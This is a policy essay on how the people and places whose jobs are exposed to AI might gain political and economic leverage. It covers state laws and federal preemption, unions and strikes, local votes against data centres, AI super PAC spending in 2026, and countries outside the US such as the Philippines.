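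This imbalance matters less for AI than it would for a technology that affected jobs in fewer places, because every state has many workers whose jobs are exposed to AI. Senators from less exposed states could still disagree with those from more exposed ones. If AI companies offer to build data centres in Wyoming while New York loses office jobs, Wyoming's senators may expect AI to help their state more than it hurts it.

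The competition for swing states doesn't put exposed workers at a disadvantage overall, either. The seven swing states have about the same share of the country's vulnerable jobs as of its population, and the Financial Times' *America's coming revolt is in the 'wired belt'* puts the income from those jobs at $119.5 billion. If swing-state voters have a weight of 1 and other voters have 0.82, the average vulnerable worker has a weight of 0.85, almost the same as the average American. The exposed workers with the most influence live in Georgia and Arizona, particularly around Atlanta and Phoenix. Fortune adds the suburbs of Philadelphia and Detroit.

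Exposed workers also have advantages that laid-off furniture workers lacked. Many are graduates with above-average pay, which makes it easier to follow a bill, donate or contact a legislator. Lawyers, accountants and therapists have professional associations, and state licensing rules already reserve some work for them. In 2025 Illinois banned companies from using AI to provide therapy and reserved that work for licensed professionals, a rare case of workers getting a law that directly protects their jobs from AI. School secretaries and insurance clerks don't have licensing protections, though some public employees have unions.

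### State laws and federal attempts to override them

Places exposed to job loss from AI can act through their state legislatures even if they have little influence in the Senate. California has 2 per cent of the senators, but its legislature makes law for 39 million people and for the companies that develop much of the world's AI. In 2025 California required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar law.

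Neither law protects jobs. Since 2025, New York has come closer by asking employers whether automation contributed to a mass layoff. The answers may help officials understand what is happening, but they won't cover firms that just stop hiring. A state that required insurers to keep human claims staff might lose the offices to another state. Illinois avoids this problem because its law covers therapy offered to people in Illinois, wherever the provider is.

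Congress can override state laws, and in 2025 Republican leaders tried to bar states for ten years from enforcing many of their AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the effort after abandoning a compromise. Tennessee had recently passed a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices, and its music industry is concentrated in Nashville. A concentrated group in a politically safe state thus had an influential senator on its side, but the vote was so lopsided that many other interests must also have opposed the proposal.

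President Trump took a different route in December 2025, with an executive order that told the Justice Department to contest states' AI laws in court. It also sought to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a poor rural state would find the funding threat harder to resist than California would. Dependence on federal money could therefore limit a state's freedom to regulate AI even if its voters want regulation.

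### Whether places would fight together

If AI displaces call-centre workers in Phoenix years before it displaces programmers in Seattle, Phoenix may have to seek limits on AI without Seattle's help. Park and Tegmark's *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) models this problem as a series of battles between people who want to restrict AI that replaces workers and people who oppose restrictions. The paper is about groups of workers, but the groups could equally be places.

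Suppose the side seeking limits is split into $m$ parts and its opponents into $n$, and the opponents have $s$ times its total strength. Each part fights with only its own share of its side's strength. A battle moves the front line by one part, and a side loses the conflict when it has no parts left. The chance that the side seeking limits wins is then

$$q=\frac{1-(sm/n)^m}{1-(sm/n)^{m+n}}$$

except when $sm=n$, where it is $m/(m+n)$. If the opponents are united and twice as strong, a united movement has a 33 per cent chance of winning. Splitting into two parts lowers the chance to 24 per cent, and splitting into five lowers it to 10 per cent.

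A movement facing weak opponents can do better divided. Against opponents with a tenth of its strength, a united movement has a 91 per cent chance of winning, while one split into five parts has a 98 per cent chance because losing a single battle no longer ends the conflict. Park and Tegmark prove that unity is best once the opponents are strong enough.

Uniting has a cost, however, and people who are safe for now may not want to pay it. Let $c$ be the cost to each member, $b$ the benefit of winning in each later period and $r$ the rate at which people discount the future. Joining is worthwhile if

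$$\frac{b}{e^r-1}\,(q_{\text{united}}-q_{\text{divided}})>c$$

Suppose Phoenix asks Seattle for help, which would raise the chance of winning from 24 to 33 per cent. If Seattle's residents value victory at $10,000 each over their lifetimes, they should each pay up to about $950. If they think their own jobs are fairly safe and value victory at only $1,000, they should pay no more than $95. They would also pay little if they thought the opponents were too strong to beat or too weak to worry about. If AI income is making them richer, they may prefer Phoenix to lose.

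Park and Tegmark's real-world examples include digital artists, some of whom dismissed AI image generators as overhyped in 2022 and had lost income to them a year later. These examples illustrate the model but do not test it, because Park and Tegmark do not also list movements that stayed divided and still won.

The model is also stricter than politics, because any member can veto unity, whereas a bill can pass without the support of Seattle's representatives. And it leaves out rewards that places can compete for, such as data centres. Its most useful lesson for AI is that each group will be tempted to wait if losses arrive one occupation at a time, but if they arrive together, nobody can assume the problem is someone else's.

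### Whether widespread losses would create a national majority

The spring of 2020 is the closest recent case of Americans losing work everywhere at once. Autor and colleagues note that the share of people with a job fell by 9 percentage points between March and April. The Senate had already voted 96 to 0 for a relief package of about $2 trillion, including an extra $600 a week for unemployed people. Factory towns that lost jobs to China never received anything comparable.

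That unanimity did not last, and the extra payments expired after about four months. The pandemic job losses were also sudden, and people expected most of the jobs to return. AI losses may come slowly, through jobs that employers never advertise, in which case no single month's losses would be large enough to force Congress to act.

In a May 2026 survey by University of Pennsylvania researchers, which Bove describes, 65 per cent of Americans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. But hardly any voters named AI as the reason for their vote that November, and people who want more regulation may disagree about what it should do. A therapist may want AI kept out of the profession, a programmer may want retraining, and a clerk may want larger unemployment payments. There are only a few AI companies, so they can agree more easily on which restrictions to oppose.

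Payments are probably the easiest policy for such a broad group to agree on, because no one has to decide which jobs to save. Kim and Pelc found that job losses outside industrial hubs were associated with more support for Democrats in 2016, and they suggest that redistribution may be enough to answer economic grievances there. A national majority might therefore secure more money for workers who lose out to AI than the factory towns ever received, but the money would not make employers need their work.

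## Bargaining power outside elections: labour, land and money

People who get little from Congress may still have something that companies need. Workers can strike, councils can refuse to let a developer build, and rich residents can pay for election campaigns in other places. AI threatens workers' leverage by doing the strikers' work. It has recently strengthened councils' leverage, because AI companies need land, electricity and water for data centres. Most of the money is in a few cities, and donors achieved less with it in the 2026 elections than they had hoped.

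### When a strike stops costing the employer

A strike works if the employer loses more by holding out than by settling. Take the insurer's claims office described earlier, whose 1,000 workers earn $60,000 a year each, or about $240,000 between them per working day. The insurer's loss for each day of a strike is roughly

$$D=(1-r)V-(1-kr)W$$

Here $V$ is the value of the work the strikers normally do in a day, $W$ is their daily pay, $r$ is the share of the work that AI can do, and $k$ is the cost of AI as a fraction of what the workers would earn for the same work. Suppose the work is worth $400,000 a day and AI costs a fifth as much as people. Without AI, the insurer loses $160,000 a day. Once AI can do about 45 per cent of the work, the loss disappears, and above that share the insurer saves money each day of the strike.

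So AI can break a strike well before it can do the whole job. The threshold is higher if unpaid claims drive customers away. If those losses raise $V$ to $1 million a day, AI has to do about 80 per cent of the work before the strike stops costing the insurer money. Workers whose absence quickly causes expensive damage will therefore keep their leverage longest.

American employers replaced strikers long before AI. In 1981 President Reagan fired striking air traffic controllers and permanently replaced them, and many private firms then took a harder line. Cramton and Tracy (1998), in *The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations*, found that strikes became rarer as the risk of replacement rose. They estimate that a ban on replacement workers would have made strikes 30 per cent more common between 1982 and 1989.

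Massenkoff and Wilmers (2024), in *Economic Outcomes of Strikers in an Era of Weak Unions*, report that participation in strikes fell by 90 per cent between 1970 and 2000. Before the 1980s, strikers gained 5 to 10 per cent in wages, but since then they have gained nothing on average. This weakens the claim that AI will take away workers' main source of power, since most American workers already had little success with strikes. Workers could still quit for a better job, but AI threatens that option too.

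### What Chinese imports did to unions

To form a union, American workers usually need the support of 30 per cent of their group to get a secret ballot, and then a majority of the votes. The number of these ballots fell from just over 6,800 in 1964 to just over 1,600 in 2008, and the decline sped up around 2000. Charles, Johnson and Tadjfar (2021), in *Trade Competition and the Decline in Union Organizing*, attribute nearly all of that acceleration to Chinese imports.

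Charles and colleagues based their method on a change in tariff law. Until 2000, Congress had to vote every year to keep tariffs on Chinese goods low. If it had refused, tariffs would have risen much more in some industries than in others. Congress then made the low rates permanent, and imports surged most in the industries that had faced the largest possible increase. The researchers used the size of that possible increase as each industry's exposure, then calculated an average for each commuting zone, weighted by local employment in each industry.

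An industry at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese competition held 11 to 21 per cent fewer union ballots than one at the 25th. For commuting zones the difference was 15 to 25 per cent, and it appeared even among workers whose own employers faced no Chinese competition. Charles and colleagues think these workers were afraid to organise, because employers often retaliate and losing a job is worse where other jobs are scarce. The effect was much weaker in states whose laws explicitly protected workers from retaliation, which supports this explanation. In the exposed industries, unions also had less to offer, because the wage rises they negotiated were 18 per cent smaller.

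Between 2001 and 2007, fear caused by weaker local job markets kept an estimated 272,000 to 483,000 workers from joining a union, compared with 32,000 to 57,000 for direct competition in manufacturing. If AI has a similar effect, it could discourage organising among people it never replaces. For example, a receptionist whose job is safe may still avoid joining a union if every other office in town has stopped hiring.

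Ahlquist and Downey (2023), in *The Effects of Import Competition on Unionization*, calculate that Chinese imports prevented 26 per cent of the fall in the overall unionised share of workers that would otherwise have happened between 1990 and 2014. Imports did reduce membership in manufacturing, but only modestly, because unionised factories tended to make better goods than their Chinese competitors. Kutam and Roth, in *A Comment on "The Effects of Import Competition on Unionization"*, reproduced the main results but found that imports explain more of the manufacturing decline when it is measured proportionally.

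Outside manufacturing, union membership rose because women without much education left shops for hospitals and schools, where unions were already established. The American Economic Association's *Global trade and unionization* (2023) reports that many of these new members were the wives and children of men who would once have worked in factories. The men more often became unemployed or took non-union work such as landscaping.

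Both studies can be right, since people can join an existing union by changing jobs even while fewer workers try to form new ones. But the new members have less leverage outside their own area than factory workers had, because a hospital strike mostly affects people who live nearby.

### What weaker unions did to politics

Unions also recruit candidates, pay for campaigns and knock on doors. *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson, 2018) examines how much this work affects politics by studying right-to-work laws, which let workers in a unionised workplace stop paying the union while keeping the benefits of its contract. The study compares neighbouring counties across state borders between 1980 and 2016, where only one of the two states had such a law.

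After a state passed a right-to-work law, the Democratic share of the presidential vote fell by 3.5 percentage points relative to neighbouring counties across the state border, and turnout fell by 2 to 3 points. Unions' share of campaign contributions fell by about 1.25 points. Campaigns became less likely to contact people in non-professional jobs, and fewer legislators came from working-class backgrounds. State policy moved to the right, including on the minimum wage. Feigenbaum and colleagues argue that unions had to put more effort into keeping members, which left less for politics.

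States that pass these laws may pass other conservative laws at the same time, but the results held when the researchers adjusted for several of those, including strict voter identification rules. The main effects come from only seven states, among them Texas, Wisconsin and Michigan.

Turnout among registered voters rose with the China shock, although it should have fallen if imports weakened unions and weak unions reduce turnout. Anger or closer races may have outweighed the loss of union organisers. That loss might have had a clearer effect on what legislators did after the election. Becher and Stegmueller (2025), in *Global competition, local unions, and political representation*, found that House members from districts hit by imports became less likely to support unemployment benefits, job training and other help for workers. Weaker unions account for about half of that change.

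This evidence conflicts with earlier work in two ways. Feigenbaum and Hall found that affected members voted for more trade protection and didn't change their other votes, whereas Becher and Stegmueller found less support for helping workers and less opposition to freer trade. Becher and Stegmueller also found that imports reduced union membership in the affected districts, while Ahlquist and Downey found that imports helped sustain it. Becher and Stegmueller have the harder statistical task because they need separate sources of variation in imports and union strength, so their estimate of "about half" deserves less confidence than the border comparison.

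### Can office workers do the same?

Few of the office workers most exposed to AI belong to a union. In 2025 the membership rate was 10.0 per cent for all American employees but 1.5 per cent in financial activities and 2.1 per cent in professional and business services, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union membership rate 10.0 percent in 2025* (2026). At the rate for finance, the claims office with 1,000 workers would have 15 union members.

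Some graduates are much more unionised. About a third of people in teaching and library jobs belong to unions, and the Department for Professional Employees, AFL-CIO's *Union Membership and Density Among Professionals Grew Again in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of professionals in unions rose in 2025. But teachers are not the workers a bank or software company would replace with AI.

Office workers have some leverage while an employer is introducing AI. Managers need staff to explain unusual cases, correct the software's mistakes and deal with customers it has confused. A union could bargain for job guarantees or redundancy pay during that period, as screenwriters bargained for rules on AI while studios still needed them. Workers who wait until the software is reliable will have much less leverage, but those who don't yet believe they are at risk have little reason to start early.

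The programmers who build AI have more bargaining power because companies compete to hire them. They can use it to get higher pay, but it does little for a clerk in the same city unless the programmers are willing to risk their own jobs on the clerk's behalf.

### Towns that refuse data centres

Even without a union, an American town can often refuse a data centre, because local governments usually control land use and a developer can't build without a suitable site and a grid connection. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and voted against development in 40 of them. The table groups the results listed in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for the election site Ballotpedia.

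| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | Passed |
| Partial bans, such as bans on large data centres | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | Passed |
| Rezoning and other steps towards specific projects | 6 | Failed |
| Non-binding statements of support | 7 | Failed |
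| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Failed |

Nine of the 40 votes against development were only advisory. More than half of all the measures were in Ohio, where several towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Votes like these also tend to happen where a project has already caused a dispute, so they probably overstate hostility elsewhere. In Ohio, at least, hostility is widespread. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building data centres.

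Some of these places lost their old employers years ago. General Motors stopped making SUVs in Janesville, Wisconsin, in 2008, and a developer has proposed a data centre for the old site. Voters there decided that any such project costing more than $450 million must have their approval. Janesville's residents no longer had much bargaining power as workers, but they still had some over the use of nearby land.

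Voters can also use this power to get better terms. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, and has set standards for their effects on the community. Perry, Ohio, requires developers of very large data centres to provide financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks.

But none of the measures Bonatesta describes deals with jobs that AI might replace. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity bills, land use and local control as voters' concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers have campaigned against for years. Some voters may also have worried about work, but the ballot gave them no way to make demands about it.

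### How far a refusal reaches

A data centre developer turned away by one town can try another. Suppose a company has 100 suitable sites, and each town would refuse as often as voters did in November, 40 times out of 41. The company would still have about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one town that accepts.

The industry as a whole would do much worse, because it wants many sites and only two or three of those 100 towns would accept. Widespread refusals could slow construction and raise its cost even if no single refusal stops a project. In practice, towns' decisions affect one another, because a refusal might encourage the neighbours to refuse too or lead the developer to offer them more money.

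Local opposition has shown little sign so far of slowing AI much. Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, quotes Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at J.P. Morgan, who expects longer negotiations, higher costs and more delays. Aliaga says efforts to slow construction before the election had either been temporary or "struggled to advance". Three places in Maine approved six-month moratoriums, which may only postpone a decision.

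State governments can also limit local bargaining power, because local authorities get their planning powers from the state and a legislature that wants the investment can usually take some of them back. Doing so would be politically risky in a state like Ohio, where most people want a pause. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat there in November after calling his opponent "the face of data centers".

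The people who control the sites are also mostly different from the people whose jobs are exposed. Upper Sandusky can refuse a data centre, but that does nothing specific for an analyst in San Jose, who can't vote in Upper Sandusky. The two would have to cooperate, with the town refusing until companies or governments agreed to help displaced workers. Residents who mainly want lower electricity bills would probably accept a data centre in return for them, even without help for displaced workers.

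Bargaining power shifts again once a data centre is built. The town has lost its chance to refuse the project, but it may find it easier to raise taxes because the company can no longer move the building. Researchers on foreign investment call this the obsolescing bargain, because the terms an investor won at the start become harder to defend once the money has been spent. The host government's advantage should be weaker with data centres than with mines, because a company that dislikes its taxes can put its next set of computers somewhere else. A county that relies on data centre taxes to fund its schools would therefore have to be careful about how much it raised them.

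### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors can spend money in places where none of their staff live. In 2026 they did so mostly through super PACs, campaign groups that may spend unlimited sums but may not give money directly to candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

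The money came from two opposing networks. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among its largest donors. Guardrails Alliance (2026), which campaigns against the network, says a handful of Silicon Valley billionaires supplied almost all of the network's money. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit, though Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred its donations from being spent on elections.

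The two sides spent the most on the Democratic primary for the 12th District in Manhattan, which took more than a quarter of all the money AI super PACs spent on congressional races. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Bores, while Public First spent about $15 million on the other side. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

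Both groups mostly backed winners in other primaries. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won, one had lost and two were still to face a vote, and that Public First had lost only with Bores. We can learn almost nothing from these win rates about whether the money changed a result, because such groups often back candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how this practice rewards friendly politicians and improves a group's win rate.

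Contested general elections are a better test, and AI groups mostly avoided them. Just before the final week, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to such races. The table, based on White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, shows the larger sums in competitive seats that were settled by the morning after the election. Some of this money went to the candidates' primaries.

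| Seat | AI group and amount | Did its side win in November? |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 million for Darline Graham | No |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | No |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques | No |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins | No |
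| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout | No |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Yes |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts | Yes |

Stan puts the South Carolina figure higher, at $4.8 million. The Democrat who won there, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline", so Graham may have lost votes because of the link with AI.

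These defeats are weak evidence that money doesn't work. Six of the seven candidates the groups helped were Republicans, and 2026 was a good year for Democrats almost everywhere. The money might have narrowed some of the defeats. The sums were also modest for Senate races, but the cryptocurrency industry spent much more, $64 million, to keep Brown from returning to the Senate from Ohio, and lost that race too.

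Voters had little chance to judge the donors' views on AI. Fortune reported that advertisements from AI and crypto groups in the Illinois primaries rarely mentioned their industries and instead promised to fight President Trump. A candidate who wins with such help has no mandate from voters on AI but may still feel grateful to the donors.

Political spending can also influence politicians it never targets. White argues that much of the crypto groups' power in Congress came from members' fear of becoming their next target, and that the loss in Ohio has reduced that fear. AI groups had hoped to build a similar reputation. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

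The industry's internal split also limited the effect of its spending, most obviously in Manhattan, where much of the money cancelled out. If the two networks agreed on a policy, their opponents would have far less money to spend against it. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent $612,000 against Buckhout in North Carolina, less than a hundredth of what AI super PACs spent on congressional races overall.

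State elections may offer donors better value, because campaigns are cheaper and voters know less about the candidates. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that both sides have begun to spend on them, and Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes super PACs funded by Meta that aim to shape AI policy in Texas and California. A few hundred thousand dollars would make little difference in a U.S. Senate race but could decide who sits on the state committee that writes a law like Illinois's ban on AI therapy.

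## Countries and outsourcing regions that use AI owned elsewhere

People in a declining American town can vote for the government that taxes AI companies, but a call-centre worker in Manila can't, even if an American client replaced that worker with American AI. Foreign governments have to bargain for a share of AI income, and some have chips, minerals or large markets to bargain with. The Philippines, which earns much of its foreign currency from call centres and back offices, was still adding outsourcing jobs in 2025, though more slowly than the industry had planned.

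### What changes at the border

When the insurer in the earlier example automated its claims office, the town lost $60 million in wages. Its older residents still received federal pensions and medical care, and Congress could have taxed the insurer's extra profit and sent some of the money back to the town.

The Philippine outsourcing industry earns about $21,000 a year per worker, so a call centre with 1,000 staff brings in about $21 million. Suppose its American client replaces the whole centre with AI that costs a fifth as much. The client then pays American companies about $4 million and saves about $17 million. The United States can tax that money, but the Philippines cannot. American voters might want to share it with displaced workers, but they would have little reason to include foreigners.

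Foreign aid is far too small to replace federal transfers. Rich countries gave about 0.3 per cent of their national income in aid in 2024, while transfers make up more than a sixth of Americans' personal income. Displaced workers also need a visa to follow the jobs abroad, whereas a graduate from Ohio can move to San Francisco without one.

A country, however, has powers that a state or county lacks. Ohio can't put a tariff on Californian software or issue its own currency. A national government can tax imported AI services, make foreign companies use local suppliers, and stop the export of something other countries need. People in a country that uses foreign-owned AI have no vote over the income it earns abroad, but their government has more bargaining power than a state or county would.

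### The permanent-periphery argument

Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, argues that the people with most to fear from AI live outside the countries that build it. By Leicht's count, 193 countries have no company developing AI at the frontier, meaning the most capable models. The essay takes three premises for granted:

- AI will keep improving, perhaps faster than it does now.
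- American developers will receive most of the economic gains.
- AI will come to dominate the economy and relations between states, so power will go to whoever can use the best models.

Americans would have some protection in that world because their government could tax AI companies, take them over or slow automation down, and the companies would make concessions to avoid this. People in other countries would have no such protection, and their exporters and service firms would face competitors using better AI, whether or not they could buy it themselves.

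Leicht also expects the United States to ration access. Developers worry that rivals will copy their models by training on the output, that criminals will misuse them, and that computing power will run short. Selling to trusted American customers first would ease all three worries. According to Leicht, no firm or government outside the United States was among the first users of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026, and Washington objected when Anthropic wanted to widen access. Leicht adds that an executive order later gave the government exclusive use of new frontier models for up to 30 days before release, and that the administration used export controls to cut off foreign access to another Claude model. One delay of a month or two might do little harm, but the losses could add up if every new model arrived late.

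In this account, rich countries without frontier AI, such as those of western Europe, are the most likely to end up on the periphery. They can afford to shut out American AI and subsidise their own AI. Their companies would then have worse tools than foreign competitors and would need protection too, and each new barrier would make it more painful to open up again. People there could still grow richer every year while their countries lost influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

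### Testing the premises

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is physically located in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

The AI operations located in a country can differ greatly from those its companies own. The *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but operations in Switzerland to only one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while operations in Vietnam are linked to four, including chip assembly and testing. The Vietnamese government can tax and inspect those plants, but foreign boards decide whether they stay. Liu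 and Turobov caution that neither hosting operations nor having the companies' headquarters is enough to give a government control.

Foreigners can also own part of an American company. Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds shares in Microsoft, Nvidia and Alphabet, so Norwegians will receive some AI income even though their country has no frontier developer. Few poor countries have savings on that scale, and a small shareholding wouldn't stop the US government from restricting exports.

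Leicht's case is weaker on how much the best model matters. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. A school or tax office could manage well with a model that far behind. A bank defending itself against hackers might not, because its safety depends on how good the attackers' AI is. Leicht makes this point about cyber defence and financial trading, where no fixed standard is good enough, and it seems right there, but in much of an economy a fixed standard is enough.

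Open-weight models might also fall further behind. Leicht thinks Chinese companies are moving away from releasing their models and will struggle to afford enough chips. A country that relies on free models cannot control whether anyone releases the next one, though it can keep those it has already downloaded. It also needs computers to run them, and most new AI chips have gone to the United States.

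### Low use and low ownership

Microsoft (2026) estimated the share of working-age people who used AI in the first quarter of 2026. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese summary of Microsoft's September report, gives the second-quarter figures.

| Share of working-age people using AI | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |
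| Global North (richer countries) | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South (poorer countries) | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| Japan | 22.5% | 24.7% |

The gap in AI use between North and South, which Microsoft describes as widening, grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points. But use grew at about the same rate in both, so the North's share stayed at about 1.8 times the South's. Microsoft's data also cover phone use poorly, which matters more in countries where many people have no computer, so the true gap could be smaller.

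Anthropic found a similar trend in the use of Claude. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48 per cent of per-person use in February 2026, up from 45 per cent, while use within the United States was becoming more even. This measure gives Singapore the same weight as Indonesia, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China.

Anthropic reported in January 2026 that national income explains much of the difference in AI use between countries. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing needed to use AI. Language also matters. In Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text for models to learn from, AI use is lower than income and internet access would predict.

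A country's rate of AI use is a poor guide to how much of the technology it owns. More than 70 per cent of working-age people use AI in the United Arab Emirates, and 64.3 per cent do so in Singapore. The United States ranks 21st in use, though its companies own most of the computing power. Microsoft's averages also imply that about two-thirds of the world's AI users live in the Global South, because its population is so much larger. Apart from China, which most definitions count as part of the South, the region owns very little of the technology.

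India exports more IT services than any other country. According to Anthropic, it accounts for 5.8 per cent of all Claude use, second only to the United States. But India has about 18 per cent of the world's people, so its use per person is about a third of the world average.

A country that uses little AI loses productivity, and its government can raise use by extending the power grid or paying for models that work in local languages. A country that owns little AI sends part of its AI income abroad and depends on foreign owners for access. Raising use would not solve this second problem and might make it worse. If every hospital in Singapore came to rely on American AI, a threat to cut off access would be far more serious than it is today.

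### The Philippines' call centres

Outsourcing brings the Philippines roughly a third of its export earnings but provides only about 4 per cent of its jobs, many of them in and around Manila and Cebu. A collapse in outsourcing would hurt those cities first, but the whole country would then have less foreign currency to buy imported fuel and food.

AI has not caused mass job losses in the Philippine outsourcing industry so far. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist J.C. Punongbayan, reports that the industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and earned $40 billion. Call centres and similar services added roughly 60,000 workers, reaching 1.68 million. The industry's targets for 2026 were 1.97 million jobs and $42 billion in export revenue (Ayeng, *IBPAP finalizing 2026 growth forecast*, 2026).

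The industry association originally aimed for 2.5 million jobs by 2028, which would now require growth of about 9.6 per cent a year. Its new best case is 2.14 million, which would require roughly 4 per cent a year, close to the 3.7 per cent reported for 2025. Punongbayan sees the cut partly as a correction of an unrealistic target and doesn't treat it as proof of an AI shock.

The association also expects revenue to grow faster than jobs. It forecasts revenue of between $43.3 billion and $50.5 billion for 2028, according to Quiambao's *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (2026). In the best case for both revenue and jobs, revenue would grow by about 8 per cent a year, twice as fast as employment, and revenue per worker would rise from about $21,000 to $23,600. The association's outgoing head, Jack Madrid, says the strategy has moved from adding staff to building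 AI skills and doing more valuable work, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026). Employment is still rising, so *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) overstates the pattern when it calls it growth without jobs.

Punongbayan cites a study in which AI assistance let customer support workers resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour, with the least experienced gaining most. With the same improvement, Philippine call centres could do their current work with 13 per cent fewer people. Employment would stay the same only if clients sent 15 per cent more work. They might send more if prices fell, or if Filipino companies used AI to take on tasks such as financial analysis and healthcare administration.

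Filipinos would be much better off if their own companies introduced the AI than if their clients did. Suppose the centre with 1,000 staff keeps its client by cutting its price from $21 million to $15 million, and does the work with 500 people and $3 million of AI. The Philippines still earns $12 million after paying for the AI, whereas it earns nothing if the client automates the work itself. Most or all of the profit from the AI goes abroad in both cases, but a company that keeps its clients still has some bargaining power.

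The totals may miss people who never got a first job in the industry, since companies might have hired more without AI and beginners usually start with the simple calls that AI handles best. National figures also can't show whether a smaller call-centre city is losing work while Manila gains it. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation has begun to take over tasks from outsourcing workers in both countries.

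American politics also threatens Filipino call-centre jobs. A bipartisan bill in Congress (the Keep Call Centers in America Bill) and proposals from the Federal Communications Commission would discourage companies from using call centres abroad. Punongbayan thinks the prospect alone could lead clients to delay expansion in the Philippines. If such a law passed, American companies might well replace Filipino staff with AI, since hiring Americans would cost much more. Filipino workers would then lose their jobs through a decision they had no vote in, and American workers might gain very little.

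### What countries can bargain with

Access to a large market is the most widely available bargaining tool. AI companies want customers in Europe, India and Japan, and governments there can tax their sales or make them follow local rules. The risk of retaliation limits how far governments can go. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The European Union, which has about eleven times as many people as Canada, would be harder to threaten, while the Philippines would be easier.

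Some countries make products that AI companies cannot do without. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. Leicht thinks such countries have little to fear while their products remain essential. But Taiwan could hardly threaten to stop deliveries, because it relies on the United States for its defence.

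China has used its minerals as leverage. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that the country has about 90 per cent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. In 2025, its export limits helped bring Washington to a trade truce. Congo has cobalt and Chile has copper and lithium, but neither has factories or an army comparable to China's.

Minerals may also strengthen a government without strengthening its people. A mine needs fewer skilled workers than a chip factory, which needs thousands who could strike or leave. A government that depends on mining income is in a similar position to an oil state. The country might then get good terms from AI companies without most of its people gaining influence.

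Countries with spare electricity can offer to host data centres. Leicht proposes that they ask for guaranteed access to frontier AI in return, and argues that the US government would hesitate to break such a deal because it would lose computing power that American companies had already paid for. This is plausible for a large host, but most hosts would be small. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. When war in Iran threatened shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis could disrupt Gulf investment but would probably not derail the building of AI computing power.

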